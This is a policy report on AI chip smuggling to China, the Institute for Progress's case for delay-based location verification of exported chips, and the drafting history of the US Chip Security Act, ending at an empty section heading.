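# The Institute for Progress, AI Chip Location Verification and the Chip Security Act

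## AI chip smuggling and the Institute for Progress

AI chips are processors built to do the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users (inference). Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, and a data-centre server typically holds eight of them. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken a large but unknown number there. Tim Fist, director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has argued that exported chips should support checks on which country they are in. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks. It had not become law by early December 2026.

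### The controls and the agency behind them

US export controls on AI chips have changed several times. In October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed controls on advanced chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that stayed within the limits and lost only 10 to 30 percent of the performance. A second round of controls in October 2023 banned those too. Nvidia's next compliant model for China, the H20, needed a licence from April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by a research group that tracks trends in AI, Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, China then restricted imports of the chip, and by April 2026 the American controls had loosened again, at least on paper.

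Each tightening of export controls made smuggling more worthwhile. In mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best chip that companies could legally export to China, and two or three times as good as the best Chinese chip (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the working paper that made these comparisons, is also the source of the best-known estimate of the smuggling trade.

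The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls and grants or refuses licences, also enforces the controls and penalises violators. It is small for the job. According to Grunewald and Fist, it had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and a single officer handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

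BIS therefore relies on exporters to screen their customers, but exporters have limited knowledge of who ends up with their products. Nvidia mostly sells to companies that assemble servers. Those companies sell to data-centre operators, often through several layers of distributors and resellers, and any of these buyers can sell again. The law gives exporters little incentive to find out where the hardware goes, since they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of the violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

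### How chips reach China

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. Usually, a buyer in China, or a broker acting for one, sets up a shell company in East or Southeast Asia, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few days at most. The shell company orders servers as if for its own use, receives them, and sends them on to China, sometimes under a false description. Chinese sellers have told reporters of shipments labelled as tea or toys.

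In 2024, the technology news site The Information traced an order by a company in eastern China for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the company set up a Malaysian business with its own website and email address, then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the GPUs temporarily, because Nvidia staff had to inspect an order of that size on site. The inspection could establish only where the GPUs were that day, and some weeks later they left for China.

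A more ambitious version uses a real cloud-computing company as the front. Such a company can order in bulk directly from a server maker, keep enough chips running to look busy, and ship the rest.

### Fist, IFP and CNAS

Tim Fist's profiles on the websites of two other Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describe an Australian with a degree in aerospace engineering who worked in machine learning and then at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, and whose doctoral research at Oxford is on the security of AI chips. He works at IFP, which focuses on science, technology and innovation policy, and is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. CNAS works on defence and foreign policy, and has published his papers on smuggling and on technology for securing the chip supply chain.

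The smuggling estimate comes from a CNAS paper that Fist wrote with Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded it. The figures are Fist and Grunewald's own, not findings of IFP or of CNAS, which takes no institutional positions.

### The estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In an October 2023 paper, they gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. People often cite the 140,000 figure without the range, although the range is more informative.

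Nobody keeps a tally of smuggled chips, so the paper relies on indirect evidence. It cites China's long record of acquiring restricted American technology and the strong demand for it. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware is public, only two used Chinese chips. The paper also draws on press investigations and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who disclosed their stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be close to 100,000 chips. The paper describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings must be fake, and the biggest deals would never appear on a public site.

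The estimate itself comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of possible totals. The simulation covers two pathways, small resellers and cloud companies acting as fronts.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers: number of vendors | 38 | 150 |
| Resellers: chips per vendor per month | 17 | 1,000 |
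| Cloud fronts: number of companies | 1 | 10 |
| Cloud fronts: chips ordered per company per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cloud fronts: share of chips diverted | 40% | 99% |

The estimate assigns a 75 percent chance that resellers were the only major smuggling pathway in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both pathways operated, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong. Multiplying the low values for resellers gives fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and multiplying the high values gives 1.8 million. Most of this range comes from sales per vendor, which vary by a factor of nearly sixty. The number of vendors varies by a factor of four and is based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which found about 70 sellers advertising online and verified 25 of them.

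The headline figure depends on the judgement that a typical vendor sells several times more chips than news reports suggest. The reports collected for the estimate give an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the estimate's range. At that rate, 70 vendors would account for 14,000 chips, a tenth of the headline figure. The geometric midpoints of both ranges, about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each, give about 118,000 chips a year, which is near the published median.

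Reports of single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips support that judgement, as does the possibility that the press missed the most professional smugglers. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which counts against it. The cloud pathway mostly raises the upper end of the estimate, since one front at the top of its range would divert 99,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist also concede that they modelled the ways smuggling could succeed more than the ways it could fail, and so probably understated its difficulty.

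In one passage they nevertheless write that the evidence "strongly suggests" a total of at least 100,000. The simulation supports the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that the total more likely than not exceeded 100,000. On these figures, smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. It may therefore have hardly mattered or have undone much of the policy.

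### A second estimate

Epoch AI published its own estimate in April 2026. Its median is much larger, at 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is not directly comparable, because it covers all smuggling through the end of 2025 and counts "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing capacity, so a newer chip can count as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China.

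The two estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 are close. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 (between 66,000 and 440,000), and the CNAS model gives 136,000 (between 17,000 and 772,000).

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on the CNAS inputs. Epoch AI estimated the flow once from the chips that leave legitimate supply chains and once from the chips on sale in China, then combined the results. The resale estimate uses the CNAS inputs, including the range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and the same wide range of sales per vendor. If Grunewald and Fist's guess about the typical seller is wrong, that estimate has the same error. They also commented on Epoch AI's draft.

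The diversion half is closer to an independent check. It starts with a list of publicly alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for claims that may be false or overstated, and scales up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of diversion is detected, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This half alone gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. But it relies heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine tenths of the computing capacity on the list, and no court has established how many chips either one sent to China.

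### The Super Micro prosecution

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Some of the cases are small. In one, which Epoch AI lists as Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In another, three defendants allegedly tried to buy chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

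The largest case by far concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they describe as a broker and "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly ordered servers in its own name; the manufacturer shipped them, often from the United States by way of Taiwan; and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

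The $2.5 billion figure often cited in the case is the value of the servers that this intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025, not of the chips inside them or of goods shown to have reached China. Prosecutors allege that most of what the intermediary ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they give a specific value for only one period, at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

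Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, while the real servers were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspector visited, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is the only one of the three convicted so far. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

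### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, would fit the second pathway in the CNAS model if the suspicions about it are right. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI entered the gap of 50,000 chips in its list of cases. The chips missing from the inventory were not necessarily smuggled to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

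In a joint statement dated 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice outlined their inquiry into Megaspeed. Commerce opened it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The statement mentions no charges against the company or Huang.

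By then the affair was a political scandal, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of parties that need a licence to receive American goods. AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that these were the first additions since October 2025, while the administration was trying not to raise tensions with Beijing. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the filing, in which BIS justified the listing by a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is not a finding of guilt.

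Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke the country's laws. Police had earlier detained and questioned Alice Huang, then released her for lack of grounds to prosecute, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

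## How location verification works and what IFP has proposed

Location verification is any way of checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed's sites was one example. Fist and IFP favour a method that needs no visit, usually called delay-based or ping-based location verification. A server sends the chip a message over the internet, and the time the chip takes to answer sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

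### Timing a signed reply

Each advanced AI chip carries its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can sign a message with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Chip makers call this attestation, and Nvidia's chips already support it for other purposes. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip's die, where it is very small and difficult to remove (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025).

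A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number for each check, so the owner cannot prepare an answer in advance. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds, so no other machine can answer for it. The chip then sends the signed number back, and the landmark confirms the signature and records how long the exchange took.

The timing matters because signals have a maximum speed. In optical fibre they cover about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to travel out and back, so:

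greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and 17 even at the full speed of light, so the chip is not in Shenzhen, however good its owner's connection is.

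The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take detours, routers add delays and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. A 500 km circle around Singapore includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur also gets a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city and therefore in Malaysia.

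Places near a border need closer landmarks. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it had not crossed into China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore suggests dense networks of landmarks near the countries where diversion is most likely.

Network researchers have known since at least 2004 that they could locate computers in this way. The main early study of the method's use on AI chips is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024. They found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls.

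GPS signals are often too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and other transmitters can imitate them. A GPS receiver also works out its own position, so a regulator would have to trust equipment that the owner controls, whereas in delay-based verification a computer outside the owner's control takes the measurements.

### Slow replies and silent chips

A short delay can rule out distant locations, but a long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may be slow or the owner may be holding the reply back. If the reply to Singapore takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen or Singapore itself. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer, as Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but they cannot use the method to prove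 that a chip is in China. AI Frontiers points out that deliberately slowing replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could prompt an investigation.

The simplest way to avoid a check is to disconnect the chip. A regulator would notice the missing reply, but chips also stop replying for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite for another purpose, found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would fail each year. Each failure would look like a disappearance unless the owner reported it, and BIS has too few officers to visit them all.

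The method also cannot locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so it would not reveal a diversion from a warehouse until the buyer missed the deadline for the first check. The H100s that the Malaysian broker housed temporarily would have passed their checks in Malaysia and then stopped responding. BIS would have learned of the diversion only after the chips had left, though still sooner than it learns of most cases now.

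Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then request a signature from a powered-on chip. Nonworking replica servers like those in the Super Micro case would fail the second check because they cannot produce a signature.

More capable adversaries might try to extract keys, interfere with network timing or take control of the landmark servers. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, argues in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) that faking locations at scale would be very difficult, since it might require extracting the key from every GPU. That argument assumes the landmark servers can be trusted. Avellar and Grunewald note that whoever controls a landmark can falsify the measurements, and that doing so would take no more effort for many smuggled chips than for a few.

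### Two assessments from September 2026

*Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the more cautious of two studies from that month. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

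They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods. Feldgoise told Emily Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The simulations don't show how much smuggling either method would stop, and Feldgoise called the size of any deterrent effect unknowable.

CSET concludes that location verification has a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But its researchers think the method's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

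Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable. They looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year, and rated six ways of checking where chips end up:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
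| Video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The method is "novel" in that nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls. Grunewald had earlier co-written the paper that estimated smuggling and recommended location verification. The two studies agree that delay checks should run continuously to produce leads, and that inspectors should follow up the suspicious ones.

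The published cost estimates are harder to reconcile. Brass and Aarne estimate under $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same work but apply the figure of under $1 million to the firmware alone, and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The size of the network may explain some of the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, quotes Brass and Aarne as proposing "several dozen" landmarks, while AI Frontiers cites research in which good worldwide accuracy required just under 500. Even $12.5 million is the price of only about 500 H100s at $25,000 each, so the technology would be cheap for Nvidia on any of these estimates, though paying people to investigate the leads would cost extra.

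Much of the technology for location verification exists. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Google already tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres, two people told Reuters (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025). Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, did not expect the firmware update to be much work for Nvidia.

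There is less agreement on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmarks. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest. CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales. Without such a record, a regulator might know that a chip was in Malaysia but not whether it was supposed to be there.

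Reporting a chip missing does not stop anyone from using it. *5G CATS* (2026) describes ping-based checks as the state of the art but criticises them for leaving enforcement to exporters, regulators and inspectors. It proposes an additional hardware chip that could act against a device outside its authorised region, which would go well beyond verification.

### From CNAS papers to an IFP proposal

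Fist first made the case for security features on chips at CNAS. *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Fist wrote with Aarne and Caleb Withers in January 2024, proposed mechanisms built into AI chips that could help enforce export controls. Around the end of that year, Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri wrote another CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*.

IFP took up the idea as an organisation in early 2025, when the White House science office asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In its submission, IFP recommended conditional export controls, which allow more exports of chips that meet a security standard. Under this proposal, BIS would tighten its restrictions on ordinary chips and exempt chips with features that prevent smuggling or hinder misuse.

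IFP first targeted a loophole in the "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued that January. The rule limited large exports to most of the world, but an exception let each company in most countries receive up to 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent, per year without a licence. IFP calculated that a smuggler could import 100,000 H100s by setting up 60 shell companies. It wanted a much lower limit in countries suspected of being smuggling hubs, but would keep the limit at 1,700 for chips with mechanisms such as geolocation.

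*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy playbook chapter published under Burga's name, gives the details. Parts of it match IFP's submission almost word for word. The chapter sets the lower limit at 200 chips per company per year for countries including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and India. A smuggler would then need 500 shell companies to import 100,000 chips. Using that many would mean more paperwork and more chances of being caught, but the companies would still cost very little compared with the chips.

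A chip would need a "High Security" certificate from BIS to be exempt from the lower limit. Burga's draft rule would let chip makers qualify starting 60 days after publication with features that allow regular location checks, such as monthly ones. Starting ten months after publication, they could also qualify with features that make a chip much less useful for prohibited purposes. Either way, the features would have to resist tampering or reveal it. The chip maker would have to demonstrate this, for instance by paying outside experts to attack the chip, and BIS could revoke the certificate if the protection failed.

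Burga's main precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet that standard. The comparison is imperfect because companies want their own encryption to work, whereas some AI chip buyers would want the location check to fail.

IFP's position on kill switches is also hard to reconcile with Burga's draft. In its submission, IFP asks for mechanisms without any "back doors" or "kill switches" that would erode trust in American technology. Yet it suggests offline licensing as a later condition for higher limits, and Burga's draft gives the example of slowing a chip by revoking its operating licence. If someone else revoked the licence, the chip's owner might well call that a kill switch. Location verification alone does not raise this problem, since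 it only produces a report.

### The public case in 2025

Fist made a narrower argument to Reuters in early May 2025. The checks would give only a country-level location, but BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location verification would separate chips that smugglers very probably had not touched from chips that deserved a closer look. This is probably the best argument for the method, because it holds even if some checks fail. But the second group must be small enough for BIS to investigate, which depends on how many honest owners fail to respond.

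In an interview with AI Frontiers two weeks later, Burga said that a check would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with the chip, or even exactly where it was. The playbook chapter puts the precision at tens to hundreds of miles and calls the method fully privacy-preserving. That is a slight overstatement, because the operator would learn that a particular chip was online and roughly where it was, which customers might reasonably regard as commercial information. But the check does not need access to the customer's data or models.

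In their June 2025 paper for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist made location verification one of six recommendations. Chip designers would add the feature through a firmware update and ask buyers to complete a first check within a month of shipping, in place of a manual inspection. Designers would keep a list of chips and buyers and tell BIS when a notable batch went missing.

The paper presents the check as voluntary, but it also suggests that BIS require regular checks from foreign owners as a condition of importing chips. Companies that needed the chips would then have little choice. Grunewald and Fist would also require companies to notify BIS within a month when more than 100 controlled chips changed owner or location abroad. If a failed check identified a missing chip, the notifications would show who last had it.

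### Rewards or requirements

Conditional controls would let a chip maker decide whether the extra sales justified adding security, while the Chip Security Act would require location verification on controlled chips for export. Burga warns in the playbook chapter that a general requirement could force companies to adopt features that are not yet commercially viable, and prefers to let them compete to develop better ones. But Burga makes an exception for requiring well-understood features that existing chips can support, and gives delay-based verification as an example.

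Rewards are worth only as much as the restrictions they lift. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, including the exception that IFP had wanted to amend. Malaysia and Singapore had faced no such limits before the rule, so Nvidia no longer had anything to gain there from a promise to relax them. The rule had also included conditional controls. To get a special authorisation, large foreign buyers had to be able to show that their chips had not left the intended country, and the rule named delay-based verification as one way to do so. A requirement in statute would not disappear so easily when an administration changed its export policy.

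The evidence that IFP supports the Chip Security Act consists of staff statements and related proposals, none of which formally endorses the bill. IFP's submission came before the bill, and Reuters published Fist's comments four days before Senator Cotton introduced it. Burga's comments and the June paper support location verification but don't endorse the bill's text.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the Commerce Department and the White House work with industry to explore location verification features on advanced chips, to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern. IFP had proposed something similar, but so had members of Congress from both parties and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in a report he co-wrote. More than a year later, location verification was still not part of export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald,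 whose study first appeared in August 2026, list it among the methods that could be ready in about a year.

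## The Chip Security Act: its text and its progress in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 3447 a week later. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists six more original sponsors, for a total of four from each party.

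The original 2025 bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of enactment. By June 2026, the deadline was a year, location verification was one option among several, and the Commerce Department's recommendations would determine how much to require. Many summaries still describe the 2025 text. For example, Legis1, a website about Congress, gave the 180-day deadline in an article that also reported the committee vote replacing it.

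### The bill as introduced

The original House text defines the chips it covers by their entries on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. Entries 3A090 and 4A090 cover powerful AI chips and the computers built around them. Two others, 3A001.z and 4A003.z, cover products that belong elsewhere on the list but reach the same performance. The definition also includes successor entries and substantially similar ones. It makes no exception for chips designed for uses outside data centres, so it would also have applied to the most powerful gaming cards.

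The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to require that covered products have "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would not need these mechanisms unless they were re-exported or transferred. The bill doesn't name a method, but it allows only techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment, so Commerce could not wait for better hardware. Delay-based verification was the obvious candidate because existing chips could support it with a firmware update.

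On the same deadline, companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The reporting duty alone would not require exporters to look for such information, but location checks would supply some of it.

The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require licence holders to supply the data. This resembles the central record that CSET recommends, but neither this version of the bill nor the later ones require Commerce to create one.

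Finally, Commerce would have a year to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and "workload verification", meaning checks on what kind of computing a chip is doing. The study would also estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Any mechanisms the Secretary judged appropriate would become compulsory within two years of the study. Later annual reports would include any recommendations for looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms. This is close to IFP's idea of conditional export controls, except that Commerce would only have to consider loosening the rules.

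### Foster's start-up block and the kill-switch clause

Before the bill's introduction, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules for checking where chips are and for preventing them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Only the location check became a requirement in the bill. The closest the bill came to a start-up block was a line in its study provision, under which Commerce would examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary had found such a method appropriate, the bill would have required chips to have it, and nothing in the original text ruled out a kill switch.

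Within about two months, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated 15 July 2025, deleted the line along with workload verification. An ANS, or "amendment in the nature of a substitute", replaces a bill's whole text. The draft also added a rule of construction, a clause about how to interpret the law, which says that nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofenced chip would stop working outside a permitted area.

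Huizenga's defence-bill amendments of August 2025 and June 2026 contain nearly the same clause, and the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 very probably does too.

The clause is weaker than a ban. Congress would not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it would not forbid them either, and the June 2026 amendment adds that it does not limit the department's other enforcement powers. The clause would assure foreign buyers worried about remote shutdown only that this law did not require it. The same list of exclusions covers location checks built into hardware, which in the June 2026 wording means checks that require physical changes to a chip, so firmware updates would still be an option.

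### Audits and certifications

The July 2025 draft doubled the deadline to a year and changed what would count as compliance. The original defined a chip security mechanism only as a security measure in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The draft added four examples:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
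- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that Commerce decides can establish location with significant confidence.

The draft still required "location verification", but a human auditor could now provide it. Accordingly, a chip now had to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The certification option suits American cloud companies with data centres abroad, which could vouch for chips they run themselves.

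In late August Huizenga prepared a similar text as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defence authorisation bill. It required a mechanism that "permits" location verification, whereas the July draft had required mechanisms that "implement" it. This discussion draft was unfinished. It made the report on the study of further mechanisms due a year before the study itself, and it still contained a drafter's question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep. The amendment did not become law.

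Under both 2025 drafts, if foreign chips undermined the bill's goals, Commerce could first extend American export controls to them through a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. If that failed, Commerce could waive any of the bill's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

### The committee's version and the vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had endorsed the bill the day before the committee took it up.

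The committee ordered the bill reported "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", a recorded vote, according to the official action line reproduced by CongressDocket. Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, gave the same count, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) described a voice vote, in which votes are not counted. Both accounts are probably accurate, because the committee postponed its recorded votes until later in the session, according to Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026). Bloomberg apparently reported the initial voice vote and Huizenga the later recorded vote. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026) confirms that the committee approved an amended text but gives no count.

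The committee's substitute no longer required Commerce to mandate location verification specifically. Within a year, Commerce would instead have to require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern, to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Ping-based checks could still meet this requirement, and Commerce would choose between them and the alternatives.

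This is a narrower question than where a chip is. Moving a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would be diversion, but the mechanism would have to detect the move only if Thailand counted as a destination of concern. That limit is reasonable for a law aimed at smuggling to China, although the mechanism could miss intermediate stops where investigators might catch a shipment.

The substitute, however, broadened the reporting duty. The 2025 versions required exporters to report when they learned of a problem. Under the substitute, Commerce would have to require a report whenever a mechanism failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have to be reported even without evidence of smuggling. This would give BIS the list of missing chips that Fist wanted, but also many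 reports of broken ones.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects to two features of the substitute. First, the audits are only "periodic", and owners can prepare for inspections that are not random or at very short notice, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Second, Commerce would have two years to study improved mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not arrive until four years after enactment. Even then they would be optional, because the substitute changed "shall" to "may".

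The bill's supporters described it in stronger terms than its text justified. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, credited the bill with "implementing location verification" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), although Commerce could have complied with the bill through audits alone.

Huizenga said in the same release that the bill supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance. Neither amounts to an endorsement by the administration, because agencies routinely comment on draft bills, including ones they oppose, and the Action Plan had recommended only exploring location verification.

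### What it would cost the government

The committee's text would cost BIS about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's official estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The money would pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Congress would have to appropriate it separately.

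Ten people is not many for a system whose value depends on following up leads. They would cost about $2.4 million a year, roughly 4 percent of what BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. The budget office also expected the bill to lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies. It made that prediction to estimate revenue from fines, so the prediction is weak evidence of how much smuggling the bill would deter.

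The estimate does not cover what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms. Exporters cannot presume that BIS will approve a licence, so new licence conditions do not count as a mandate on business under federal budget rules. The budget office identified only one private mandate, a duty on companies without licences to supply information on request, and expected it to cost less than the reporting threshold of $214 million a year.

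### The June 2026 amendment

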